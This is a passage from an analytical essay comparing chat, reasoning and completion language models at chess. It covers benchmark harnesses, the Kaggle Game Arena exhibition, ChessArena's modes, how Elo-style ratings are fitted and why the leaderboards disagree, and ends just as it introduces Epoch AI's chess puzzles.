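The two models differ most in how they play without the list of legal moves. Removing the list also required switching from the standard diagram to FEN, because the diagram doesn't show castling rights or en passant squares. The right comparison is therefore with the version that has both FEN and the list, as the paper's appendix explains. Without the list, o4-mini falls from 95.0 to 86.7, which could be chance, while Grok 3 Mini falls from 63.3 to 36.7. Grok 3 Mini evidently relied on the list, while o4-mini could mostly work out legal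 moves for itself, at least within three attempts. The paper's main text instead compares o4-mini's 86.7 with the 73.3 it scored using the standard diagram and the list, and so describes it as playing better without the list.

The diagram seems to have hindered o4-mini, which scored 22 points higher when given the position in FEN. Ozsvald lists an upside-down board for Black among the "curious choices" of a recent paper whose set-up matches that of *LLM CHESS*. A sample board in the earlier version of *LLM CHESS* has White's pieces at the top and no letters or numbers at the edges, so a model has to count squares from an unusual side.

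That may also partly explain why both models scored higher as White, Grok 3 Mini by almost 17 points. Between equal players, White scores about 54%, so playing White instead of Black is worth only about 8 points, and it should hardly matter against an opponent that moves at random.

Adding the earlier moves changed the quality of play more than the results. The blunder rate of o4-mini fell from 11.2% to 1.6%, but its score rose by only 3 points. A model can avoid blunders, stay far ahead and still fail to give checkmate within 100 moves. The earlier moves may help because they show how the position arose, or because they give the model a second way to check where the pieces are.

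Some stronger models had trouble mainly with the commands. In one experiment, DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini proposed replies, and another chat model from the GPT-4.1 family wrote the final one. The score rose to 62.9%, from 32.3% for R1 alone, and no game ended early. GPT-4.1 had won only one of 80 games on its own, so most of the wins must have come from R1's proposals. The same arrangement raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 41.9% to 78.9%.

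"Failed instructions" is a broad category. The harness treats both illegal moves and unreadable commands as invalid replies. Across 76 models, the team counted about 123 unreadable or invalid commands and 75 illegal moves per 1,000 moves. Some models chose an illegal move even after being given the list of legal ones. Saplin describes a model that played without trouble until move 74, then could not pick a move from a list of about ten. It kept writing a code that resembled one on the list, perhaps because the correct code was rare in its training data.

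Other tests also show that format and legality are hard to separate. *ChessArena* gives most models the list of legal moves because they can't play effectively without it, and several still make illegal moves more than 5% of the time. Pleiss and colleagues asked for only one reply per position, a much simpler task than giving a series of commands. In their test, 0.07% of GPT-4o's answers were badly formed, compared with 14.4% of Claude Opus's. These answers counted as illegal moves and made up nearly half of Claude Opus's total.

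### No game record to continue

All of the study's non-reasoning models are chat models, and none of them continues a game record, so the gap between 45.4% and 0.7% is between reasoning and chat models. This is the study's main limit for comparing reasoning models with completion models. When a reader objected to the omission of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, Saplin replied that the model was obsolete and that his harness, which works through conversations, could not run a completion model.

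The rules also leave out the text that brings out chat models' chess skill. The models get a diagram and a list of UCI moves in the middle of a conversation. One version includes the earlier moves, but it lists them in UCI instead of the standard notation of game archives, and the team tried it only with the two reasoning models. GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct when Dynomight had it write out the game before each move, yet its November 2024 version won only 3 of 71 games here. The low scores show how chat models play under these rules, and the models may play much better with a better prompt.

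The reasoning models played under the same rules, and the best of them still won. Written analysis may help a model most when it has no game record to continue.

Acher's games give a rough idea of how a completion model might compare. Against a random player, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct won all but one of the games it completed and drew the other. If the 16 games cut short by formatting errors count as losses, its score is 73%, about the same as that of o4-mini (low) under the standard rules. If those games are excluded, its score is 99%. The conditions were quite different, because Acher gave the model the full record of each game. Still, a model that writes no analysis can evidently beat a random player almost every time if the prompt suits it.

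## Tournaments between language models

*LLM CHESS* tested models against a random player and an engine. In a tournament, language models play each other, so a model can win simply because its opponent blunders more or is the first to fail to produce a legal move. The best-known event of this kind took place from 5 to 7 August 2025 on Game Arena, a platform that Google DeepMind had just launched with Kaggle, Google's site for data science competitions.

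### The Kaggle exhibition

Chess.com's preview, *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025), lists eight entrants from six companies, seeded by their results in preliminary test matches. Tontuf Techies' *Meet Kaggle's Game Arena* (2025), a blog post on the platform, reports that at each turn the models received the position in FEN and the moves so far in PGN, but no list of legal moves. They worked from text alone, without tools such as a chess engine. After an illegal move, a model got three more attempts, and it lost the game if those were all illegal too.

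Each match had up to four games. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* gives 2.5 points as enough to advance, but the models usually played all four games even when the match was already decided. Pinhata (2025), in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, reports the quarterfinals, Chessdom's *Grok vs o3 Open AI is the final of Kaggle Arena* the semifinals, and Firstpost's *Magnus Carlsen grills Elon Musk's Grok 4* (2025) the last two matches:

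| Round | Winner | Score | Loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterfinal | o3 (OpenAI) | 4–0 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) |
| Quarterfinal | o4-mini (OpenAI) | 4–0 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Quarterfinal | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 4–0 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) |
| Quarterfinal | Grok 4 (xAI) | 4–0 | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) |
| Semifinal | o3 | 4–0 | o4-mini |
| Semifinal | Grok 4 | 3–2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Third place | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5–0.5 | o4-mini |
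| Final | o3 | 4–0 | Grok 4 |

The fifth game between Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was an Armageddon game, a tiebreak in which a draw counts as a win for Black.

Kimi K2 was the only chat model in the field. The other seven were reasoning models or, like Claude Opus 4, had a thinking mode. Kimi K2 lost all four games through illegal moves, and none lasted more than eight moves. Pinhata, who followed its comments, found that it played good moves while it could follow known openings. After that, it sometimes put pieces on the wrong squares, and at other times it had the squares right but made mistakes about how the pieces move.

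If a model had four attempts per move, each with an independent 50% chance of being illegal, it would have about a 6% chance of forfeiting on each move and would lose within eight moves in about 40% of games. It would lose four games in a row this way less than 3% of the time. Kimi K2 must therefore have either attempted illegal moves much more than half the time once it left the openings it knew, or kept repeating the same mistake.

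Reasoning models had a milder form of the same problem. According to Pinhata, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini began their games like strong players, then started inventing positions and blundering. o4-mini still gave checkmate twice. Claude Opus 4 played well for nine moves in its first game against Gemini 2.5 Pro, then pushed the pawn in front of its king to g5, which lost the pawn and exposed the king. In the fourth game of that match, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 32 points of material ahead, with two queens, but still gave away pieces before it delivered mate.

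### A queen for a queen

One game of the final shows how much the result could depend on which model made the last big mistake. McShane's *Spectator* column *LLM chess* (2025), unrelated to the benchmark of that name, prints the moves. o3 had White against Grok 4, and for ten moves both followed a much-analysed line of the Sicilian Defence. On move 11, o3 pushed a pawn and opened a diagonal to its own queen, which Grok 4 attacked with a bishop. o3 should have moved the queen, but instead it defended her with a bishop of its own and lost the queen for a bishop.

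On move 16, o3 captured a pawn on d6 and gave check, which led to this position with Black to move:

```
8 | r . . . . . . r
7 | . . q n k p p p
6 | p . . P . . . .
5 | . p . p . . . .
4 | . . . N . P P .
3 | . . . . . B . .
2 | P P P . . . . P
1 | . . K R . . . R
    a b c d e f g h
```

White's pawn on d6 attacked both the king on e7 and the queen on c7. Grok 4 could keep its queen only by capturing the pawn, with either the king or the queen. It captured with the queen, and the white knight moved from d4 to f5, attacking both the king on e7 and the queen on d6. o3 won the queen for the knight. If Grok 4 had captured with the king, the knight could still have given check from f5, but it would not have attacked the queen on c7.

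To see this, a player has to look one half-move ahead and check where a single knight can go. Grok 4 was five points ahead in the diagram by the usual piece values (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1). By move 21, each side had one rook left, and o3 had six pawns to Grok 4's five. Grok 4 resigned on move 54.

McShane considers the standard of play woeful but much better than ChatGPT's chess two or three years earlier. Most games in the event ended in checkmate rather than disqualification. Almost all the games began with the Sicilian Defence, which he attributes to how much has been written about it.

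### What the grandmasters thought

Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, commented on the final and estimated Grok 4's rating at about 800 and o3's at about 1200, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI o3 checkmates Grok in a chess showdown*. He compared Grok 4 to a club player who has learned only opening theory, and said it made "chess-related moves" at the wrong time. He thought o3 looked like a real chess player and praised how it turned its advantages into wins.

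According to the BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament*, Hikaru Nakamura, another grandmaster, said on his livestream that Grok had made many mistakes in the final and OpenAI's model had not. In the game in McShane's column, though, o3 lost its queen for a bishop on move 12. o3 was the better player in the match, but its opponent let it recover from an error that would normally decide a game.

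After the quarterfinals, Pinhata wrote that Grok 4 did not share the other models' weaknesses and seemed to look deliberately for undefended pieces. Within two days, after Grok 4 repeatedly lost its queen in the final, he called its earlier strength an illusion. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said before the final that the company had spent almost no effort on chess.

### The ranking behind the exhibition

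A four-game match is a small sample. If two equally strong players never draw, one of them wins all four games in one match out of eight. Knockout results also depend on the pairings, because a strong model that meets the eventual winner in the first round can finish no higher than a weak one. Grok 4 reached the final through a single tiebreak game against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would have faced o3 if that game had gone the other way.

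Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the post that launched the platform, presents the knockout as entertainment and bases the ranking on an all-play-all system, in which every model plays every other. Google planned more than a hundred games per pair, but the organisers later gave the number as over 40, in a statement quoted in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025). Tontuf Techies names ten models, so at 40 games per pair each would have played 360.

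Tontuf Techies also describes how Kaggle calculated the ratings. It used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player i a strength s_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

The procedure chooses the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Setting s = 10^(R/400) gives the Elo formula from the first section, so the strengths can be expressed as ratings R. These ratings compare the models only with each other. To estimate equivalent human ratings, Kaggle also had the models play Stockfish at levels 0 to 3, whose ratings on the human scale it treated as known.

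Chessdom gives estimated human ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. The other figures below, and the average costs, come from Tontuf Techies:

| Model | Estimated human rating | Cost per move |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1686 | 7.7¢ |
| Grok 4 | 1395 | 33.5¢ |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1343 | 4.1¢ |
| o4-mini | 1109 | 4.0¢ |
| GPT-4.1 | 759 | 0.6¢ |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 703 | 15.6¢ |
| Claude Opus 4 | 667 | 24.5¢ |
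| DeepSeek-R1 | 664 | 9.5¢ |

The blog lists o3's rating as 2,500 instead of 1,686 and calls it grandmaster level. The higher figure is not credible, because o3 gave away its queen in the final and the same post concludes that current models are far below human experts. The figure may be a simple error, or an early estimate based on too few losses, since a Bradley–Terry rating has no upper limit for a player who wins every game.

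o3 is rated 1686 and Grok 4 is rated 1395, so o3 should score about 84% against it. Without draws, o3 would win a four-game match 4–0 about half the time, so its 4–0 win in the final was unsurprising. Grok 4's expected score against Gemini 2.5 Pro is only about 57%, so their 3–2 semifinal was unsurprising too. The top four happened to finish the knockout in the same order as in the ranking.

The models' estimated ratings on the human scale are less certain than their ranking. The strength of a weakened Stockfish level is itself an estimate, as Acher warned about his own tests. Karvonen put level 0 at about 1300. If that is right, a model rated 664 should score about one point in 40 games against level 0, the weakest engine in the calibration, so its rating depends mostly on its results against other models. Carlsen guessed ratings about 500 and 600 points lower than Kaggle's for the same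 two models, but he saw only a few games and did not specify a rating pool.

The lower half of the table also does not fit a simple division between reasoning and chat models. GPT-4.1, a chat model, is rated about 90 points above Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Claude Opus 4 could use up to 24,000 tokens to reason about each move and cost about 40 times as much as GPT-4.1. In the *LLM CHESS* experiments, however, GPT-4.1 won only one of 80 games against a random player. It may have done better on Kaggle partly because the prompt there included the game record, the kind of text from which chat models play best.

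Kelly (2026) reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* on 2 February that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Google's updated ranking, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 generation. Google scheduled a streamed match between the top two models for that week.

### ChessArena and its four modes

Kaggle let each model work in its usual way. *ChessArena*, from researchers at Nanjing University, Baidu and UESTC, another Chinese university, changes how much a model may write. Its 13 language models played over 800 games in four modes. Bullet and Blitz are named after fast time controls, although no clock runs:

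- In Bullet, the model has to name a move at once, and the harness rejects an answer that contains any reasoning.
- In Blitz, a chat model may reason before it moves.
- In Standard, a reasoning model has to write out its working.
- In Blindfold, the model doesn't see the board. It gets the moves as a conversation and has to work out the position.

Except in Blindfold, models received the current position in FEN notation and the last ten moves. Most entries also received a list of legal moves. After an illegal move, a model could retry up to five times.

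The ratings follow the Glicko system, which adds a measure of uncertainty to Elo. Every player starts at 1500 with a rating deviation of 350, and the deviation shrinks with each game. The true rating should lie within about two deviations of the estimate 95% of the time. To save games, the team paired players with similar ratings, since those results are the hardest to predict and so tell the most. About 30 games brought a new player's deviation below 100. These are some of the results:

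| Player | Mode | Legal moves listed | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-1100 | – | no | 2220 | 2058–2382 |
| o3 | Standard | no | 1948 | 1793–2101 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking | Standard | yes | 1830 | 1729–1929 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Standard | yes | 1819 | 1659–1979 |
| GPT-4.1 | Blitz | yes | 1686 | 1588–1784 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Blitz | yes | 1654 | 1555–1751 |
| GPT-4.1 | Blitz | no | 1623 | 1525–1721 |
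| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Standard | no | 1616 | 1469–1762 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Blitz | yes | 1553 | 1454–1650 |
| Random player | – | yes | 1524 | 1425–1621 |

(The team's own fine-tuned model, a small one, came in just below Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

Maia-1100 is a neural network that imitates amateurs and is named for the rating of the players it learned from. Its Lichess bot is rated about 1600, well above those players, as one would expect from the voting effect that Zhang and colleagues described. *ChessArena* rates the same network at 2220, so none of these ratings should be read as human ones.

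No language model beat Maia-1100. Based on the ratings, o3 would score about 17% against it, and the two models' rating intervals overlap slightly. Maia-1100 played only 44 games in total, too few to rule out an occasional win for o3. Maia-1100 also did better on other tests in the study. It solved 74.6% of 1,008 Lichess puzzles, compared with 55.6% for o3, 14.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7.2% each for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move matched the solution.

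Reasoning models lead the ranking, but the ranking compares different models, since Blitz was for chat models and Standard for reasoning models. Their advantage also varies a lot. Without the list of legal moves, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped by about 200 points to the level of GPT-4.1. The team limited reasoning models to 16,384 tokens per answer, which may have weakened some of them. Grok 4, which did not take part, averaged over 22,000 tokens per move in Kaggle's games.

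### Continuing the moves or rebuilding the board

The Blindfold mode bears directly on the difference between continuing a record and analysing a position. The team gave the models the same 1,000 positions in each mode and counted how often they named a legal move and how often they found one of Stockfish's three best. These are the percentages without a list of legal moves. The columns marked "board" refer to Standard for the first four models, which are reasoning models, and to Blitz for the four chat models:

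| Model | Legal, board | Legal, Blindfold | Top three, board | Top three, Blindfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0 | 86.9 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking | 90.7 | 43.6 | 36.0 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 68.7 | 40.5 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5 | 44.6 | 23.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6 | 72.7 | 29.3 | 20.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4 | 77.3 | 18.2 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.2 | 75.3 | 17.0 | 17.2 |
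| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.7 | 66.0 | 16.9 | 13.7 |

When given the board position, all four reasoning models made more legal moves than any chat model. When given only the moves so far, every reasoning model made fewer legal moves and every chat model made more, though some improved only slightly. Three of the four chat models then made more legal moves than every reasoning model except o3.

The team read the answers to find out why. DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao tried to reconstruct the board in writing but made errors, especially in conversations of more than 90 turns. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B mostly just continued from the last move. The team calls this lazy and close to guessing, but it is roughly what a completion model does. It produced a legal move about three times in four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed to reconstruct the position without writing much.

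Continuing the moves helped with legality more than with move quality. GPT-4.1 found a top-three move less often in Blindfold than when it was given the board. About 24% of DeepSeek-R1's legal moves in Blindfold were top-three moves, close to the 28% for GPT-4.1. However, DeepSeek-R1's legal moves came mostly from shorter games, in which the position is easier to reconstruct.

### Google's claim about intuition

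In the February update, Kelly writes that language models rely on "pattern recognition and 'intuition'" to reduce the number of moves they consider, much as people do, rather than calculating by brute force like Stockfish and other engines. As evidence, she cites the models' written thoughts, which refer to piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety.

The first part of this claim is almost certainly right, since a reasoning trace has room for only a few lines of play. Carlsen joked during the final that o3 went through d6, e6, a knight to c6, g6 and a knight to f6 before settling on d6. That would be five of the 20 or more legal moves in a normal opening position.

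However, the written thoughts are weak evidence. Llama 4 Maverick used the same kind of vocabulary in an analysis that was mostly false, and in Parfenova's rook endings, explanations that named a typical theme accompanied worse moves. Kimi K2 and Grok 4 also relied on pattern recognition without checking. They played the opening well, then played badly once the positions became unfamiliar.

*ChessArena*'s Bullet mode comes closer to testing whether writing out reasoning helps, because models must choose a move without doing so. GPT-4.1 was rated about 100 points lower in Bullet than in Blitz, DeepSeek-V3 about 170 lower and Qwen3-235B about 110 lower. Any one of these drops could be chance, but all three models did worse in Bullet.

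On the 1,000 positions, however, the effect of removing reasoning depended on the model. With the legal moves listed, GPT-4.1 found a top-three move in 25.9% of positions with reasoning and 25.0% without it. The share fell from 24.9% to 17.8% for Qwen3-235B and from 26.7% to 16.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The random player found a top-three move in 14.8% of positions. Written reasoning therefore added almost nothing to the quality of GPT-4.1's moves. Without it, GPT-4.1 still showed some chess knowledge, while the other two models showed very little.

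Kelly writes about reasoning models, but none of them played in Bullet. The closest evidence on them comes from an experiment by Pleiss and colleagues, in which GPT-5 played far better after random openings when it reasoned longer. In such positions, intuition may supply the candidate moves, but the quality of play also depends on the written reasoning, which Kelly's description omits.

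## Which kind is stronger: reading the ratings together

By 2026 several public leaderboards rated language models at chess, and their ratings for the same model differed by as much as 1,000 points. The differences come partly from how each leaderboard calculates ratings and partly from how it makes the models play.

### Fitting a rating to a set of games

Chess federations update a player's rating as new results come in. The team behind *LLM CHESS* instead held the ratings of the engine's levels fixed and looked for the single rating that best explained all of a model's results. If E_i(R) is the score that the Elo formula predicts in game i for a player with rating R, and S_i is the actual result (1, 0.5 or 0), the fitted rating is the R at which predicted and actual scores add up to the same total:

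Σ_i (S_i − E_i(R)) = 0

Suppose a model scores 24 points in 30 games against an engine rated 500. It has scored 80%, so E must equal 0.8, and solving for R gives

R = 500 + 400 × log10(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 741

The standard error depends on the number of games and on how evenly matched the players are:

SE = 1 / ((ln 10 / 400) × √(Σ_i E_i(1 − E_i))) = 1 / (0.00576 × √4.8) ≈ 79

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 155 points, which puts the model's rating between 585 and 896. The average chess.com user is rated 611, so after only thirty games, the model could be slightly worse than that user or almost 300 points better. The team also adds 35 points to every rating because its models always played Black, which would raise this model's rating to 776.

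Halving the interval takes four times as many games. The interval also depends on the opponent. Thirty games against an equal opponent give an interval of ±124, while a 97% score over 30 games against a much weaker one gives about ±364. A strong model's games against a random player are therefore a poor measure of its strength. If it wins them all, the equation has no solution, and the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, the public ranking that grew out of the same project, leaves the rating blank.

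The error formula treats every game as a win or a loss. If the 24 points came from 18 wins and 12 draws, the results varied less than the formula assumes, and an interval based on their actual variation would be about ±95. The published intervals are therefore probably too wide for models that draw a lot. In another respect they are too narrow, because they cover only chance variation in the results. If the engine's true rating were 400 instead of 500, the model's rating would also be 100 points lower, and playing more games would not reveal the error.

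### Four ratings for Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google's reasoning model Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview appears on at least four leaderboards. Three of the figures are second-hand. The ChessBench figure comes from Claude's summary, *ChessBench*, and two others come from The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that collects benchmark results. The fourth comes directly from a public leaderboard that one enthusiast calibrates to the Classical ratings of the chess site Lichess.

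| Leaderboard | Rating | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ChessBench | 1149 | July 2026 |
| LLM Chess | 1511 | April 2026 |
| AI Chess Leaderboard, reasoning list | 1874 | April 2026 |
| Lichess-scale board, high effort | 2178 | November 2026 |
| Lichess-scale board, medium effort | 2037 | November 2026 |

On the Lichess-scale board, the model played 18 games at high effort and 60 at medium, and the 95% interval for its high-effort rating runs from 1973 to 2384. With samples this small, the 141-point difference between the settings could easily be chance. An unchanged model's rating can also change over time. For example, a day after the newsletter gave 1874 on the AI Chess Leaderboard, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed 1869.

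Chance can't account for a gap of 1,000 points, though, and the scales themselves differ. One way to see this is to look up players that do not change from one leaderboard to the next, such as the random player and the Maia-1100 network:

| Player | LLM CHESS | Lichess-scale board | ChessArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | −122 | 400 | 1524 |
| Maia-1100 | not rated | 1628 | 2220 |

*LLM CHESS* measured the random player's rating in 1,000 games against each of four engine levels. The Lichess-scale leaderboard sets it at 400 by convention, because Lichess gives no lower rating. In *ChessArena*, the random player's rating stayed close to the starting value of 1500.

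These scales also can't be converted by adding a constant. Maia-1100 is 696 points above the random player in *ChessArena* and 1,228 points above it on the Lichess-scale board. By the Elo formula, the random player should score about 1.8 points in 100 games against Maia-1100 in the first case and less than 0.1 in the second. Even a single project can produce two ratings for Maia-1100. Wizwand's *Chess Playing on Maia 1100*, which seems to reproduce another table from *ChessArena*, lists it at 1979. In that table, Gemini 2.5 Pro is rated 1450 after only four games, with an interval that reaches down to 967, so its rating still mostly reflects the starting value.

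### When a rating depends on the harness

If the leaderboards differed only in where they put zero, the distance from the random player to a given model would be the same on each. This can be checked for LLM Chess and the Lichess-scale board, which both rate several of the same models. The LLM Chess figures below come from the paper for o3, The Aggregate Digest for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, and a May issue by Doroshenko for GPT-5.5. Distances on LLM Chess are measured from the paper's rating of −122 for the random player.

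| Model | Points above random, LLM Chess | Points above random, Lichess-scale board |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (medium on the second board) | 1,634 | 1,637 |
| o3 (low on the first board) | 880 | 934 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 1,209 | 685 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 1,655 | 64 |

The ratings in the first two rows agree closely, probably in part by luck, since o3's interval on the Lichess-scale board is ±255 points. The ratings in the last row differ widely. GPT-5.5 took first place on LLM Chess in May 2026, 21 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. That lead means little, since each model would need over 1,000 games against equal opponents to get an interval of ±21. On the Lichess-scale board, the same model at the same effort is barely better than random and almost 1,600 points behind Gemini. Its rating there has an interval of about ±116 from 41 games, so the number of games can't explain the result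 either.

The two harnesses test models under different conditions. LLM Chess gives the model a list of legal moves and three attempts, but no earlier moves. On the Lichess-scale board, the model receives the position as a FEN and a diagram, the game so far, and any reasoning it wrote earlier, but no list of legal moves. It gets one retry after an illegal move and forfeits the game if the retry is also illegal.

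A model that often forfeits has no single Elo rating that fits all its opponents, because it can lose to any of them by making illegal moves. GPT-5.5's first attempt at a move was illegal 2.4% of the time. If half of its retries also failed, it would forfeit on 1.2% of its moves and lose 38% of its 40-move games that way, no matter whom it played. Even if it won all the others, it would score 62% against a random player, which corresponds to a rating only 85 points above that player's. The same score against Maia-1100 would put it at about 1713. Games against weak opponents therefore pull its rating down severely.

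It is unclear how many games GPT-5.5 forfeited, and its share of legal moves is not enough to determine the number. Gemini 3 Flash at medium effort made illegal first attempts about as often (2.1%) but has a rating of 1866. Either Gemini corrects its illegal moves far more reliably on the retry, or GPT-5.5 also plays worse moves under this prompt.

The rule penalizes early models most. o1 was one of the first models to beat a random player in Saplin's tests, but on the Lichess-scale leaderboard it chose an illegal move 7% of the time and is rated 148, well below the random player. The random player has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games there. Two random players seldom checkmate each other, so most of these wins must be forfeits.

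ChessBench's rating of 1149 is harder to interpret because Claude's summary omits the opponents and the prompt. ChessBench's top five models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) are within 134 points of each other, while the same five span more than 1,500 points on the Lichess-scale board. Claude describes 1149 as novice strength on a human scale, but the summary includes no evidence that ChessBench's scale matches the human one. The newsletters also reported the AI Chess Leaderboard's figure of about 1870 without its rules or opponents.

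### The old completion model and its successors in one pool

The Lichess-scale board is the most useful of these rankings for comparing the two kinds of model, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct has played there too. After 118 games it had a rating of 1643, and 99.6% of its first attempts were legal. Here it is with some of the reasoning models that followed:

| Model | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Cost per game |
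|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Sept 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | $0.04 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 148 | 33–262 | 83 | $1.63 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 | $1.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | Nov 2025 | 1963 | 1813–2112 | 51 | $2.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (medium) | Feb 2026 | 2037 | 1923–2152 | 60 | $1.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | July 2026 | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 | at least $1.20 |
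| GPT-6 Astra (high) | Sept 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | at least $1.58 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (medium) | Oct 2026 | 2025 | 1902–2148 | 36 | $0.10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | Nov 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | $0.35 |

On this evidence, reasoning models passed the completion model in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, a little over two years after the completion model's release. The lead is 320 points, with a margin of about 180 once the uncertainty in both ratings is included. A player 320 points ahead should score about 86%. No reasoning model released earlier is rated above 1643 on the board. Kelly reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Google's own ranking in February 2026, which is consistent with the Lichess-scale board, where the same two models rank highest among those released by then.

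OpenAI took longer to overtake its own gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. GPT-5.1 was rated 1430 and GPT-5.6 Sol 1587. GPT-6 Astra was the first to be clearly ahead, by 353 points, three years after gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came out.

The best reasoning models are now a good deal stronger than the completion model, though the size of their lead depends on how much weight one gives to small samples. Gemini 4 Carbon is 600 points ahead but has played only 13 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro at medium effort has played 60 games and is 394 points ahead of the completion model, give or take 150, which corresponds to an expected score of about 91% against it.

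Most reasoning models rank below gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Only 19 language model entries rank above it, and 14 of those are Google's. Some of the 19 are the same model at different effort settings. Dozens of entries with reasoning turned on rank below it, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 at high effort, with ratings between 1010 and 1148. Anthropic's best entry, Claude Fable 5.2, has a rating of 1867 after 11 games, which are too few to establish that it is ahead of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

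Reasoning still helps individual models. GPT-5.1 is rated 487 with reasoning turned off and 1430 at high effort, and Claude Opus 4.5 rises from 175 to 1010. The next-best entry that the board counts as non-reasoning is roughly 1,000 points below gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The question is therefore why modern models play so poorly when they answer a chess prompt directly, and the earlier evidence on chat formats and training data is relevant to it. For many of these models, written analysis closes most of the gap with a model that simply continues a game, but not all of it.

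The completion model's rating of 1643 may not be directly comparable with the reasoning models' ratings, because it is unclear which prompt it received. The leaderboard's rules describe one prompt for all players, with a FEN, a diagram and a request for a move in UCI, but Acher found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays better from a bare game record. If it received the common prompt, 1643 may understate its strength. If it received a bare record, the two kinds of model played under different conditions. Its rate of legal moves is high, almost the same as in the 2023 tests, which suggests that it received something close to a bare record.

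The ratings are also on different scales. Using a survey of players, the board converts a Lichess rating of 1740 to about 1468 on FIDE's scale, so 1643 would convert to an even lower figure. Acher's FIDE-style estimate of 1750 for the same model, from *Debunking the Chessboard*, is therefore about 300 points higher. The board's author also expects language models to do worse against people than these ratings imply, because people are better at finding a weakness and exploiting it repeatedly.

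### Separate lists for continuation and reasoning

The AI Chess Leaderboard has separate lists for continuation and reasoning. On 25 April 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest, the continuation list had 212 models, led by Gemini 3 Pro Preview with a rating of 1810. The reasoning list had 264 models, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with a rating of 1874.

If both lists use the same scale, the leaders are only 64 points apart, and the leader of the reasoning list should score about 59% against the leader of the continuation list. This small gap is weak evidence that continuation is almost as good as analysis, because the leader of the continuation list is also a reasoning model. The lists apparently differ in how the model is asked for a move, and a model such as Gemini 3 Pro may well analyse the position before continuing the game record. One leader is also a later version of the other, so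 part of the gap may come from three months of further development.

A clean comparison would put the same model on both lists and ensure that, for the first list, it wrote nothing before moving. The leaders' ratings don't provide that comparison, but they do suggest that a strong modern model can play well from a prompt designed for continuation. This would be surprising if developers had trained the ability out of it.

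### Epoch AI's puzzles

A model's results in whole games depend on both the quality of its moves and its ability to keep going for 40 turns. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* tests single decisions. Its 100 positions come from games that a program generated. Both sides play their first six moves at random to take the game out of known openings. A version of Stockfish weakened to a randomly chosen rating then plays on to the end. Full-strength Stockfish searches the game for positions with exactly one best move that the weakened player missed. The program discards a position if the best move captures an undefended piece or takes a more valuable piece with a less valuable one. About one simulated game in five yields a usable position.

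The model receives the position in FEN notation and submits a starting and a destination square, and only the best move counts. It may write up to a million tokens per puzzle. An engine went wrong in every one of these positions, so the set probably contains few puzzles that a model can solve by playing the most natural-looking move. A completion model would also have no game record to continue, so the puzzles measure progress among reasoning models but are of little use for comparing the two kinds.

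When Epoch published the benchmark in December 2025, the best score was below 40%. The Aggregate Digest reported that by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 64%, the highest score of the 55 models tested. The benchmark has 100 puzzles, so the margin of error on such a score is about 9 points either way.

Epoch released a second version on 14 October 2026 to fix problems found by its own staff and by Generality Labs, a firm that audits benchmarks. The first version counted an answer as wrong if a model used up its tokens without submitting a move, which several Claude configurations often did. The new version lets a model continue after it reaches its output limit and requires an immediate move once the total budget is gone. It also checks answers by exact comparison instead of having a language model judge them. Epoch re-ran every model it could and describes the new scores as broadly similar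 to the old ones, though not exactly comparable.

To give the scores some context, Epoch had five people solve 20 randomly chosen puzzles each, without engines or AI:

| Player | Rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
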